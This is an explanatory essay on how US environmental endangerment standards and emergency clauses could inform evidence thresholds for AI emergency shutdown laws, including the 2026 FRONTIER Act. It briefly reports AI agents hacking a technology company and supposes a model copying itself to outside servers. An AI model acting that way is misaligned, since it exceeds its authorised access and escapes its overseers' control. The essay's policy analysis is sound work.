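# Endangerment standards in environmental law as a model for AI emergency triggers

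## What an endangerment finding is and why an AI emergency law needs a test of evidence

An endangerment finding is a formal determination by a United States government agency that a product or pollutant endangers public health or welfare. Under several environmental statutes, the finding allows or requires the agency to regulate. The agency can make the finding before anyone is hurt and without proving that harm is certain. The statutory test it applies is called the endangerment standard.

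People drafting AI laws face the problem that Congress wrote the endangerment standard to solve. Suppose a Commerce Department official learns that an AI system may be about to cause great harm. The company's own testers disagree about what they saw, and nothing has gone wrong yet. A shutdown would cut off many customers and might prove unnecessary. If Congress gives this official the power to order a shutdown, it must also decide how much evidence she needs before she uses it.

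Members of both parties proposed AI bills in 2026, many of them after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face that summer, according to the public broadcaster WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, and the bill defines the category by the computing power used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow an order only after the government determines that a listed kind of incident "has occurred". Both bills were pending in mid-September 2026.

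### The parts of a trigger statute

An emergency trigger is the condition that a statute requires before the government may order an immediate halt or restriction. It is one part of a larger mechanism, in which a finding leads to a power or duty to act, then to a remedy, and finally to court review.

Under an endangerment standard, an agency must find that something endangers the public before it can regulate it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a petrol additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA found that lead met this test, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the resulting limits in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). For car exhaust, Congress required the agency to determine both that the polluted air endangers people and that emissions from new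 cars cause or contribute to that pollution. The second determination is called the cause-or-contribute finding. An AI statute would need a similar finding wherever several companies' systems could be adding to the same danger.

The statute determines what legal effect an endangerment finding has. A finding on petrol additives allowed the EPA to regulate them, but listing a common air pollutant required the agency to issue national air standards within a year, which the states then had to meet on a fixed timetable. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had set a higher bar for listing, an actual "adverse effect" on health, and thought this reasonable because so much disruption followed automatically. Whether a threshold is too high or too low therefore depends on what it triggers. A single finding can also support many rules. In 2009 the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public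 health and welfare, and according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), that conclusion underpinned federal rules on vehicles, methane and power plants. When the agency rescinded the finding in February 2026, it also rescinded the vehicle standards.

The FRONTIER Act would also allow much faster remedies than the one the EPA chose for lead, which was a gradual cut over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes a provisional order that the Secretary could issue on a "preliminary determination" and that would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would lapse after 90 days, and could continue only with a new finding. Either order could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of the model.

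The last part is review of the order. Under the same bill, the company could ask for an expedited hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It could also take the matter to the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

### How likely, how soon, how sure

"How much evidence is enough?" is three questions, and a statute can be strict on one of them and lenient on the others.

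One concerns how likely and how grave the harm must be. In the lead case, the D.C. Circuit refused to tie danger to a fixed probability and held that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" could count as endangerment, as could a greater risk of a lesser harm. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of ten thousand deaths may justify action as much as the certainty of a hundred deaths does. As a formula, the government may act when the probability of the harm, *p*, multiplied by its size, *h*, passes some level, so the probability required falls as the harm grows. The judges did not extend this rule to the extremes. They pointed to an earlier case in which the worst kind of nuclear disaster was so improbable that the regulator could give it minimal consideration, and they doubted that a certain but trivial harm would justify regulation. The limit on improbable harms matters for AI because some feared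 harms are enormous and their probabilities are disputed. Without a minimum *p*, the government could justify any order by describing a terrible enough harm.

A harm can be likely and grave but still ten years off, which leaves time for ordinary procedure. Under pesticide law, the government could suspend a product at once if it posed an "imminent hazard". In a 1972 decision that it later recalled in the lead case, the D.C. Circuit found it enough that serious harm was substantially likely within the "year or two" that the normal process would take. "Imminent" therefore meant too soon for the normal process to deal with. This is a sensible way to define an emergency, because a fast process is needed only when the normal one would be too late. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present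 or impending but sets no time limit for the harm. A model could pose a risk today of a disaster several years from now, and a court would have to decide whether that counts.

The remaining question is how sure the official must be of the facts. Imagine two officials who hear that a model has copied itself to outside servers, one from an anonymous tip and one from the server logs. If the report is true they face the same danger, equally grave and equally close. They differ only in how sure they can be that it is true. The D.C. Circuit put rough numbers on this. Scientists, it wrote, treat a claim as fact at about 95 per cent certainty, while an ordinary civil lawsuit needs only 51 per cent, and an agency making policy need not meet the scientists' standard. (The 95 per cent figure is loose. A result that passes the usual statistical test is not thereby 95 per cent likely to be true. The contrast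 between the laboratory and the courtroom survives the correction.)

Likelihood and certainty are easy to confuse because people express both as percentages. An official can be 90 per cent sure that a model gives its users a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the other 10 per cent of her belief is that there is no risk at all, the overall chance is 0.9 per cent, and that single number is enough for placing a bet. The law has reason to keep likelihood and certainty separate because courts check them differently. On questions of fact, the D.C. Circuit wanted to see that the agency had attended to the evidence closely enough for a judge to follow, but on assessments of risk it asked only for "adequate reasons and explanations".

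Even that court confused how certain a harm is with how soon it will occur. Several environmental statutes have emergency clauses that require an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and the judges cited the phrase as a way for Congress to demand "more certain endangerment". But "imminent" refers to how soon a harm will occur, which is separate from how certain it is. An AI bill that borrows the phrase will have the same ambiguity unless it defines each word.

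### Agencies, records and courts

An agency is a part of the executive branch that carries out work Congress has delegated to it. It can do only what a statute authorises, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. Much of what agencies do is rulemaking, which means writing regulations that bind the public. An agency usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers the significant ones, and issues a final rule with reasons. There are exceptions, including one for "good cause", which the Congressional Research Service covers in a separate overview.

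As it works, the agency compiles a record of the studies it consulted, the comments it received, the hearing transcripts and its own analyses. In the lead case, the record ran to more than 10,000 pages. If someone sues, the judges rely on that record rather than holding a new trial of the science.

Courts review most decisions of this kind under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, checking whether the decision has a rational basis in the record. Under the Supreme Court's leading account, from 1983, an agency fails if it relied on considerations that Congress did not mean it to use, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. Judges must uphold a decision that passes, even if they would have decided the other way. This leaves agencies so much room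 that the D.C. Circuit said it might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead on the same 10,000-page record.

Judicial review still has force, and it applies mostly to the agency's explanation. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges may consider only the reasons the agency itself gave, so they cannot uphold a badly explained decision by supplying a better argument. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an EPA air-pollution rule on hold because it found that the agency had probably failed to respond properly to one public comment. An AI order signed over a weekend would have no comment period. Its record would be whatever material the official had when she signed it, and whether such a thin record is adequate depends on what Congress required her to show.

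In the lead case, decided in 1976, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statutory phrase "will endanger". But in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide what a statute means for themselves, though they may find an agency's view persuasive and must respect any discretion Congress has granted. If Congress writes "imminent" into an AI law and leaves it vague, judges will ultimately decide what it means, possibly after the emergency is over.

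### False alarms and missed emergencies

A trigger can lead to a false alarm, which is an order to halt when there is no danger, or a missed emergency, which is a failure to order a halt when there is danger. With the same evidence, a statute can make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so reducing both requires better evidence.

How sure an official should be before ordering a halt depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do. Let *q* be the chance that the danger is real, *M* the harm from a missed emergency and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *F* if she orders a halt and *q* × *M* if she holds off, so a halt is the better choice when *q* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is one half, which is the standard of proof in an ordinary civil lawsuit. If a missed emergency is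 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to one per cent.

The formula assumes that the halt would prevent the harm and that somebody can estimate *F* and *M*. In an AI emergency, both estimates would be partly guesswork. The formula does show that a standard of proof depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, which science cannot supply. In the lead case, the manufacturers insisted that the EPA decide on facts alone. The D.C. Circuit sided with the agency, which claimed the right to make "an essentially legislative policy judgment" about the risks of protecting the public too little or too much.

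### Why environmental law, and where the comparison strains

Judges and agencies have spent half a century applying endangerment standards to substances that nobody fully understood at the time. Some of the arguments from those cases apply to AI with little change. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, argued that its product was nothing like a plague or a hurricane, because communities know from experience what those do. An AI developer could make almost the same argument today. The D.C. Circuit replied to Ethyl that a new kind of threat has no past disasters to learn from, and that Congress had meant to spare the country from having to learn through disaster.

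The most obvious difference is speed. Most endangerment findings have led to slow rulemaking, and few to emergency orders. The EPA gave its first notice on leaded petrol in January 1971 and issued the final health-based limits in November 1973, after a court had ordered it to decide within 30 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act's emergency section can run for 45 days, less than a twentieth of that time. The EPA used the time to publish three versions of its health assessment, and it revised its reasoning after critics had examined the earlier ones.

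## 1977 to 2000: a lower threshold, the courts' limits and a power little used

The EPA won *Ethyl*, the leaded-petrol case, in 1976 because a majority of the D.C. Circuit read "will endanger" to cover a risk of harm. A smaller panel of the same court had first ruled for the manufacturers, so the words could evidently be read more strictly. Congress settled the question in August 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act.

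The 1970 Act used different tests for petrol additives ("will endanger"), car exhaust ("endangers") and the listing of common air pollutants (an "adverse effect"). Congress replaced all three with nearly the same phrase. The listing section, *Air quality criteria and control techniques* in the U.S. Code, now covers pollutants whose emissions, in the EPA Administrator's judgment, "cause or contribute to" air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

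The new phrase mostly confirmed what the D.C. Circuit had already held about petrol additives, but it greatly lowered the threshold for listing. After 1977 listing needed no more proof than a petrol rule did, although it still automatically triggered national standards and state plans. Congress also eased some deadlines. *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), in the Environmental Law Reporter, explains that Congress had reopened the Act partly because the 1970 clean-up dates had proved unrealistic.

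### The phrase, word by word

The House committee that drafted the new wording explained its reasons in H.R. Rep. 95-294. Much of what follows comes from that report, which Chief Judge Wright of the D.C. Circuit later quoted at length in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980).

The phrase "in his judgment" gives the decision to the Administrator. The committee expected data on air pollution to remain limited for years, and it wanted judges to ask only whether the Administrator had assessed the risk reasonably, not to act like "a combined Ph.D. in chemistry, biology, and statistics".

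"Cause or contribute to" covers a source that supplies only part of the pollution, and it sets no minimum share. The committee wanted the EPA to look at the cumulative effect of all sources, so that no polluter could avoid regulation by blaming the others. In the section on new industrial plants, however, Congress kept the requirement that sources contribute "significantly."

The phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" is new. "Anticipated" makes the finding a forecast, and "may" means the forecast need not be certain. "Reasonably" sets a limit that a court can enforce, since the agency must be able to show how it got from its evidence to its prediction.

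Congress kept "endanger", which already refers to a risk, so the full phrase requires only a forecast of risk. The EPA has to show that a reasonable person with the same evidence would expect that a substance may put people at risk, not that it certainly does or that it will make them ill. The committee said it had chosen the new wording to stress the Administrator's duty to assess risks before anyone could prove harm.

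"Public health" includes the health of people who are unusually sensitive to pollution, such as those with asthma. The Act defines "welfare" broadly, to include effects on soils, crops, visibility, climate, property and personal comfort.

None of these words sets a minimum probability, and read literally they might justify regulating almost anything, which the committee did not want. For some pollutants, scientists had found no level below which harm stopped, so some people had suggested setting air standards at zero. The committee rejected this "no-risk philosophy" as impractical because it ignored all economic and social consequences. But it left the agency and the courts to distinguish reasonable forecasts from far-fetched ones.

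### The national lead standard, and erring on the side of caution

The first major test concerned lead. The EPA had spent years defending its finding that lead was dangerous, but it wanted to rely solely on its restrictions on lead in petrol rather than list lead as a common air pollutant. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1975. A federal court ordered the agency to list lead by the end of March 1976, and an appeals court agreed that the EPA had no choice, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (1977).

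In 1978 the EPA set the national standard at 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. It reached the figure by working backwards from the blood of small children, the group it considered most at risk:

- It took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child. At about that level, lead clearly begins to interfere with the body's production of haem, the part of the blood that carries oxygen.
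- It decided to keep 99.5 per cent of children below that level. Blood lead varies from child to child in a known pattern (a lognormal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 1.3), so the average child had to be at about 30 ÷ 1.3^2.576, or roughly 15.
- It assumed that 12 of those 15 micrograms came from food, dust and other sources, which left 3 for the air.
- Each microgram per cubic metre of air adds about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood, and 3 ÷ 2 gives 1.5.

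The result depends heavily on the judgements behind it. If other sources contributed 10 micrograms rather than 12, the same method would give a standard of 2.5. If the highest safe level were 40, where symptoms of anaemia begin, it would give about 4.2. Whether an early chemical change in the blood counts as harm therefore changes the standard by nearly a factor of three. Much of the industry wanted a standard of 5.

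The EPA also changed its reasoning halfway. It first proposed 1.5 because it considered the chemical change harmful from 15 micrograms upwards. After critics questioned this, it raised the harmful level to 30, switched to the 99.5 per cent method and arrived at 1.5 again. A sceptic might suspect that the EPA chose the new reasoning to keep the same number. The D.C. Circuit did not object, because the record supported the final reasoning.

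Two challengers took the standard to court. St. Joe Minerals, a lead producer, argued that the EPA should have considered the cost of compliance. The court found that Congress had deliberately left cost out of this decision, and told the company to take its complaint to Congress. The Lead Industries Association argued that the agency could protect people only from effects that were "clearly harmful". The court rejected that argument too. Wright read the law as directing the Administrator "to err on the side of caution", and reasoned that waiting for doctors to agree would defeat its purpose of preventing harm. The agency needed evidence in the record for its conclusions about health, but not a medical consensus.

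Strictly, the case was about how stringent a standard should be once a pollutant is listed, and that section of the Act has its own wording, including an "adequate margin of safety". The judges acknowledged that the House committee had been explaining other sections in its report, but they used the report as a guide to the spirit of the whole Act.

### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

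Five days later, on 2 July 1980, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result under a different law. The case concerned benzene, an industrial chemical found in petrol and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had limited benzene in the air to 10 parts per million since 1971. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 part per million.

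OSHA did so under a general policy on substances that cause cancer. It presumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the new rule, it asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 was dangerous. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". A study of two Ohio plants had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers exposed in the 1940s, but the report OSHA received had wrongly put their exposure at between zero and 15 parts per million.

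The rule was also expensive for what it did. OSHA itself estimated that the equipment would cost $266 million, and only 35,000 workers would have breathed less benzene as a result. In one part of the refining industry, the cost was $82,000 for each of 300 workers. The rule exempted petrol stations, which employed more than 795,000 people.

Stevens wrote for a plurality of the Court, short of a majority. He held that OSHA must find that existing exposure poses a significant risk, and that a lower limit would reduce it, before considering what was feasible. The plurality gave the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, which clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. The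 plurality left the wide range between these two risks to the agency's judgement.

It also placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show by substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk of serious harm to health. OSHA's cancer policy had required industry to show that some level was safe.

The plurality's test sets separate requirements for how likely the harm must be and how sure the agency must be of that likelihood. The two examples illustrate the first requirement, and "more likely than not" is the second. This can produce odd results. Suppose one official is 51 per cent sure that a chemical kills one exposed worker in a thousand, and otherwise thinks it harmless. She can regulate it. Another official is only 10 per cent sure that a second chemical is dangerous, but if it is, it kills one worker in ten. She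 cannot regulate it, although she should expect about twenty times as many deaths. The D.C. Circuit's approach in the lead case, which let a graver harm make up for a lower probability, would have supported regulating the second chemical.

The plurality did soften the test. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths. Trilling (1981), a former Justice Department lawyer, drew on this in *"Potential For Harm" As The Enforcement Standard For Section 7003*. He read the benzene and leaded-petrol cases together as allowing regulation on a scientifically supportable showing of potential harm. That is a fair reading of what the cases have in common, but it plays down the difference in how sure the agency has to be.

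The two laws led to different answers because their wording differs. The workplace statute defines a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, so a rule is not "necessary" until the agency has found a risk worth reducing. Without that finding, the statute's requirement of the most protective feasible limit would have applied to every trace of every carcinogen. The Clean Air Act's wording gave judges less basis for requiring such a finding. It refers to what the Administrator may reasonably anticipate, and it requires him to set air standards with a margin of safety for dangers that research has not yet found.

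The statutes only partly explain the different results. The EPA had identified an effect in children's blood and calculated how many children its standard would protect. OSHA had made no comparable estimate for benzene at 10 parts per million, so it might have struggled under a more generous law as well. The Court was also badly split. Justice Powell joined most of Stevens's opinion, and Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had delegated too much of its power to the agency. The four dissenters thought the plurality had imposed a requirement that Congress had not written.

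OSHA could still regulate when it had quantitative evidence of risk. Six weeks after the benzene decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of OSHA's workplace limit on lead, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980) records. The benzene test could also stop the agency from acting. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes how the Labor Secretary later applied it to dust in cottonseed oil mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity and unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, but the Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce.

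### Eight pollutants in twenty years

The EPA had more legal freedom to regulate than OSHA but used little of it. The clearest evidence is its record on hazardous air pollutants, toxic substances that mostly harm people living near the plants that emit them. The 1970 Act required the agency to list any such substance that might increase deaths or serious illness, and the 1977 amendments added the "reasonably be anticipated" wording to this provision too. By 1990 the EPA had listed eight: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides, inorganic arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had issued standards for all of them except coke oven emissions.

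The easier test did not lead to more findings. Five of the eight pollutants were already on the list when Congress changed the wording. Of the three that the EPA added over the next thirteen years, Congress had specifically ordered it to make a decision on two, arsenic and radionuclides.

One reason the power was little used is that listing a substance obliged the agency to regulate it. The agency had 180 days to propose a standard and about another 180 to make it final, and the standard had to protect health with "an ample margin of safety". For a substance that causes cancer and has no known safe level, this seemed to require zero emissions, which could mean closing an industry. An official who expected that result would have a strong motive to keep studying the chemical rather than list it. Each listing also needed its own scientific case and exposed the agency to another lawsuit. The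 EPA listed benzene in June 1977 but did not issue its first final standard for it until June 1984.

To avoid requiring zero emissions of vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic, the EPA based its 1976 standard on the best available control technology. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to start by deciding what level was safe, without considering cost, rather than from the available technology. It could weigh cost only when adding the margin of safety. But the court also said that "safe" did not mean free of risk, and it treated a level as unsafe if it posed "a significant risk of harm". The idea of significant risk, from the benzene case, now applied in clean-air law, where it helped the agency because it no longer had to require zero emissions.

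By 1990 Congress had lost patience and wrote a list of 189 hazardous air pollutants into the statute. It told the EPA to set standards based on what the best-controlled plants in each industry were already achieving, and to review the remaining risk years later. Congress also reversed the burden of proof for listed substances, so anyone who wants one removed must show that it may *not* reasonably be anticipated to cause harm. The EPA can still add substances by making its own finding, which it first did in January 2022.

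### MTBE, the additive that replaced lead

One of the 189 was methyl tertiary-butyl ether, or MTBE. Refiners added it to petrol as lead was withdrawn, because it also stops engines from knocking, and later to make petrol burn more cleanly. It dissolves easily in water, moves through the ground faster than the rest of the petrol and breaks down slowly. Some people can taste it at two parts per billion. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks, and Santa Monica in California had closed wells that supplied half its water.

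The law professor Thomas McGarity, in *MTBE* (2004), traces the problem to five decisions in which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced it. The first was the withdrawal of lead. Before banning an additive on health grounds, the EPA had to find that its replacement would not produce equally or more dangerous emissions. It checked how the replacements it expected, a group of compounds called aromatics, would affect the air. Nobody in the American industry had yet proposed MTBE, so this is the weakest of the five examples of a missed chance.

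The second is the most telling, because it came out of the 1977 amendments themselves. They banned new petrol additives unless the EPA granted a waiver, which required a company to show that its additive would not damage catalytic converters and other devices that clean car exhaust. In December 1978 the agency turned down one company's request for MTBE because it had supplied too little information about these effects. In February 1979 it approved a request from the oil company ARCO. The EPA had to grant the waiver if the exhaust equipment was safe, so it did not consider groundwater or any other danger. To stop MTBE on health grounds, the agency would have had to start a separate rulemaking and prove endangerment itself, because Congress had not required companies to show that their additives were safe for people.

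A third chance came in the mid-1980s, when a committee of federal agencies reviewed MTBE under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the EPA order companies to test a chemical. Oil companies had known since about 1980 that MTBE was turning up in groundwater after leaks, but ARCO assured the committee that losses from tanks would be "extremely small". At a meeting in December 1986, the EPA's project manager pointed out that there were more than 700,000 underground petroleum tanks and that about 30 per cent leaked. The EPA negotiated for over a year and in 1988 settled for a programme that mostly tested inhaled MTBE. The companies agreed to very little testing of the effects of swallowing it, as people would in drinking water.

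Later that year the agency issued rules that allowed single-walled tanks, though it agreed that they would probably leak more than double-walled ones. The rules gave owners ten years to upgrade old tanks. The agency reasoned that widely available methods could clean up any spills. That was plausible for ordinary petrol, but those methods work poorly on MTBE.

Congress made the last decision in 1990. The law that listed MTBE as a hazardous air pollutant also required cleaner petrol in the smoggiest cities, with at least 2 per cent oxygen by weight. MTBE was the obvious way to comply, and by 2000 about 87 per cent of this petrol contained it. McGarity found no mention of groundwater in the floor debates of either chamber.

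McGarity wrote with hindsight, and he took much of the industry history from documents in a lawsuit against oil companies. The scale of the harm is also debatable. The industry noted that tests had found measurable MTBE in only 1.9 per cent of California's public water systems. MTBE causes cancer in rats and mice, but by early 2000 nobody had reported a study of its health effects in drinking water. The proven damage was foul-tasting water and the cost of replacing it, while the cleaner petrol had cut emissions of benzene, which is known to cause cancer in people. The lack of health studies is part of McGarity's complaint, because the EPA had the power to order them and had let the companies avoid them.

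In March 1999 California's governor ordered the removal of MTBE from the state's petrol. A year later, twenty-one years after granting the waiver, the EPA announced that it intended to start writing a rule to limit or eliminate MTBE.

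## Emergency clauses in environmental statutes and how they have been used

A rule like the one the EPA announced for MTBE takes years to write. Congress also wrote emergency clauses that let the agency stop a polluter first and argue the case afterwards. These clauses resemble an AI halt more closely than rulemaking does, because the agency can direct an order at one company and act within days on the evidence it has.

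Section 303 of the Clean Air Act applies to any pollution source that "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. According to EPA guidance (1999), the agency can use it even against a plant that obeys every regulation, or a pollutant that no regulation covers.

Section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal waste law, has a similar clause. The section, titled *Imminent hazard* in the U.S. Code, covers waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, titled *Emergency Powers* (2019) in the Code, uses nearly the same words for contaminants in drinking water but protects only "the health of persons".

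The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it. The agency must go through a cancellation proceeding to revoke the registration permanently. The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* section lets the agency suspend the registration in the meantime if this is "necessary to prevent an imminent hazard".

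All four clauses give the power to the EPA's Administrator, but the conditions and time limits differ.

| Clause | Conditions for an order | How long the order lasts | Hearing or court step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | A lawsuit would be too slow; the EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its facts | 60 days, plus 14 if the EPA sues within that time, or longer if the court agrees | The EPA must sue to keep the order in force |
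| RCRA, section 7003 | The EPA must notify the state | The section sets no limit | The section requires none; the EPA can sue to enforce the order |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1431 | State and local authorities have not acted; the EPA consults them if practicable | The section sets no limit | The section requires none; the EPA can sue to enforce the order |
| FIFRA, emergency suspension | The emergency leaves no time for a hearing first | Until a final decision on suspension, but only 90 days if the EPA does not start cancellation | The maker can request a fast hearing and can go to court at once |

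Whether an order expires determines who has to go to court. An order under section 303 expires unless the EPA sues, so the agency has to defend its evidence to a judge within two months. Section 7003 sets no expiration date, so a company that objects to an order has to find a way to challenge it.

Congress expanded the EPA's emergency power under section 303 in stages. In 1970 the EPA could only ask a court to act, and only if state and local authorities had done nothing. The 1977 amendments let the agency issue its own orders, but these lasted 24 hours, or 48 if it also sued. In 1990 Congress raised the limit to 60 days and dropped the condition about state inaction. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order for AI models is much closer to the 1990 limit than to the 1977 one.

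### A near danger and a distant harm

Courts have read "imminent" in these statutes differently from ordinary speech, where an imminent harm is one that is about to happen. In a passage that Trilling quotes, the House committee behind the drinking-water clause explained in 1974 that the risk must be imminent but "the harm itself need not be". The committee's example was a contaminant about to enter the water supply that might make people ill only after a long delay.

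Trilling reads "imminent and substantial endangerment" as requiring that exposure be imminent and the harm substantial. A 1980 Arkansas case, *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.*, illustrates the distinction. The company had stored waste containing dioxin, which scientists suspected of causing cancer and birth defects. The highest concentrations were in containers under a new roof, where nobody was likely to touch them, and the court found that these posed no present threat. But dioxin had also reached a nearby creek, at a few parts per trillion. The court found an imminent and substantial endangerment because the chemical was escaping and nobody knew of a safe level.

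In a case about a landfill in Burlington, Vermont, the court found an imminent endangerment even though nobody had shown any harm to the marsh the landfill was leaking into. About a tenth of the landfill's contaminated liquid was reaching the marsh, but lead in the test wells was generally below the limit for drinking water. An expert testified that such a marsh could tolerate toxic chemicals for a long time before it showed signs of stress.

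The EPA concluded from such cases that a present threat is imminent "no matter how distant the manifestation of actual harm may be". This makes the clauses useful against pollutants that cause harm slowly, but it means that the word "imminent" barely distinguishes an emergency from a chronic problem. Some judges have read the clauses more narrowly. In 1985 a federal appeals court said that the matching clause in the Superfund law, which covers abandoned waste sites, applied "only in emergency situations". In 1980 an Oklahoma judge defined an emergency under section 7003 as a situation in which the Act's ordinary provisions would take too long. That definition is close to the D.C. Circuit's test for pesticides, though the same judge accepted that starting a chain of events that could cause serious injury might be enough.

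These cases suggest how a court might read the FRONTIER Act, which does not say how soon the harm must be expected. A judge who followed them could uphold a halt to prevent a disaster that was still years away. If Congress wants to limit the power to cases where ordinary procedure would be too slow, it would be safer to write that limit into the test.

"Substantial" is also a low standard. Courts have accepted a "reasonable cause for concern" that health or the environment is at risk, and the EPA does not have to estimate how many people will be exposed or die. Judges look at the quantity of the substance, how dangerous it is and how likely people are to come into contact with it, and one of these alone can be enough. The later rulings that the EPA cites did not require numerical risk estimates, although Trilling, a year after the benzene decision, had expected "substantial" to mean something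 closer to the Supreme Court's "significant risk", backed by estimates such as one extra cancer in a million people. However, the House committee of 1977 said the agency should not use section 303 where the risk was "completely speculative in nature" or the threatened harm was insubstantial.

The word "may" in section 7003 lowers the threshold further. Congress added it in 1980, changing "is presenting" to "may present". An endangerment is already a risk, so the EPA now needs only evidence of a possible risk, much as the 1977 phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" requires only a forecast of one. A federal appeals court rejected the argument that section 7003 was only for emergencies, because "may present" did not suggest emergency conditions (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter, 1984).

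Section 303 still uses "is presenting" rather than "may present". The EPA doubts that Congress meant anything by the difference. In its view, the wording would at most require emissions to be under way or reasonably predicted, not just theoretically possible. The distinction could matter more for AI, because a company might argue that a model it has not yet released "is presenting" no danger to anyone. That argument would be harder to make under "may present".

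A court can find endangerment under a lenient test without ordering a severe remedy. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a company was discharging iron ore waste containing asbestos fibres into Lake Superior and the air of a Minnesota town. The statute used the word "endangering", which the appeals court considered a lower test than "imminent and substantial endangerment". The trial judge had ordered an immediate stop, which closed the plant. The evidence about the air was fairly strong, since people who inhaled asbestos dust at work had later fallen ill. For the water there was only a medical theory that swallowing the fibres might also cause cancer. The appeals court decided that this evidence justified making the company clean up on "reasonable terms", but not closing the plant.

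### Birmingham and St. Croix

The EPA first used section 303 in Birmingham, Alabama, in November 1971. Particulate matter (fine dust and soot) had averaged 725 micrograms per cubic metre over 48 hours, a level that officials considered harmful to health. The agency could not yet issue its own orders, so it went to the federal district court. On 18 November the judge signed a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue before a full hearing. The order curtailed operations at 27 steel-making plants, by the EPA's count. The weather improved the next day and the court lifted the order.

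The EPA alleged in its complaint that a combination of sources, including the defendants' plants, was endangering people, without stating how much each plant was contributing. The agency therefore did not have to trace the dust to individual chimneys, which would have taken far longer than the episode lasted. The plants had been running for many years, but the measurement was new. Because the weather changed so quickly, it is hard to tell how much the order itself helped. The episode did show that a false alarm need not do much harm if a court is willing to lift an order after a day.

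Regulators later set levels in advance for this kind of episode. Federal rules for state air plans include three stages, "alert", "warning" and "emergency", for five common pollutants. Each stage requires stronger measures than the one before, and the early measures are meant to keep pollution from reaching the emergency level. In the 1990s the EPA considered fixed levels that would clearly justify action under section 303, and it proposed a programme for short bursts of sulphur dioxide, which can trigger asthma attacks. The agency insisted that it could still act below any such level. Numerical levels suit pollutants that can be measured continuously and whose health effects are already known, but they would not have helped with a chemical that nobody was measuring.

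In 2021, the flares that burn off waste gases at the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, failed and released hydrogen sulphide, sulphur dioxide and other pollutants. Oil droplets fell on the surrounding community. The EPA ordered the refinery to stop operating, according to *Part 1* of Adashek's history of section 303 of the Clean Air Act.

Several of the other cases she lists also began with visible injury or exposure. In August 1994 the EPA shut down the Minerec chemical plant in Arizona after releases of hydrogen sulphide had sent people to hospital, and later allowed limited production with monitoring devices. In 1997 it closed a foam factory run by Trinity American Corporation after people nearby had suffered severe headaches, chest pain and dizziness. That year it ordered the Shallow Water refinery to stop all activities and keep children off the property,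 after finding asbestos fibres in the air, loose asbestos on the ground and children playing in it.

The courts would have let the agency act on risk alone, but in these cases it could cite illness or direct exposure. There are exceptions, such as the EPA's 2014 order requiring a frozen-dessert company to remove about 2,000 pounds of ammonia from its freezer system and make repairs. Adashek mentions no injuries in that case.

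### Dacthal, eleven years from the data demand to the order

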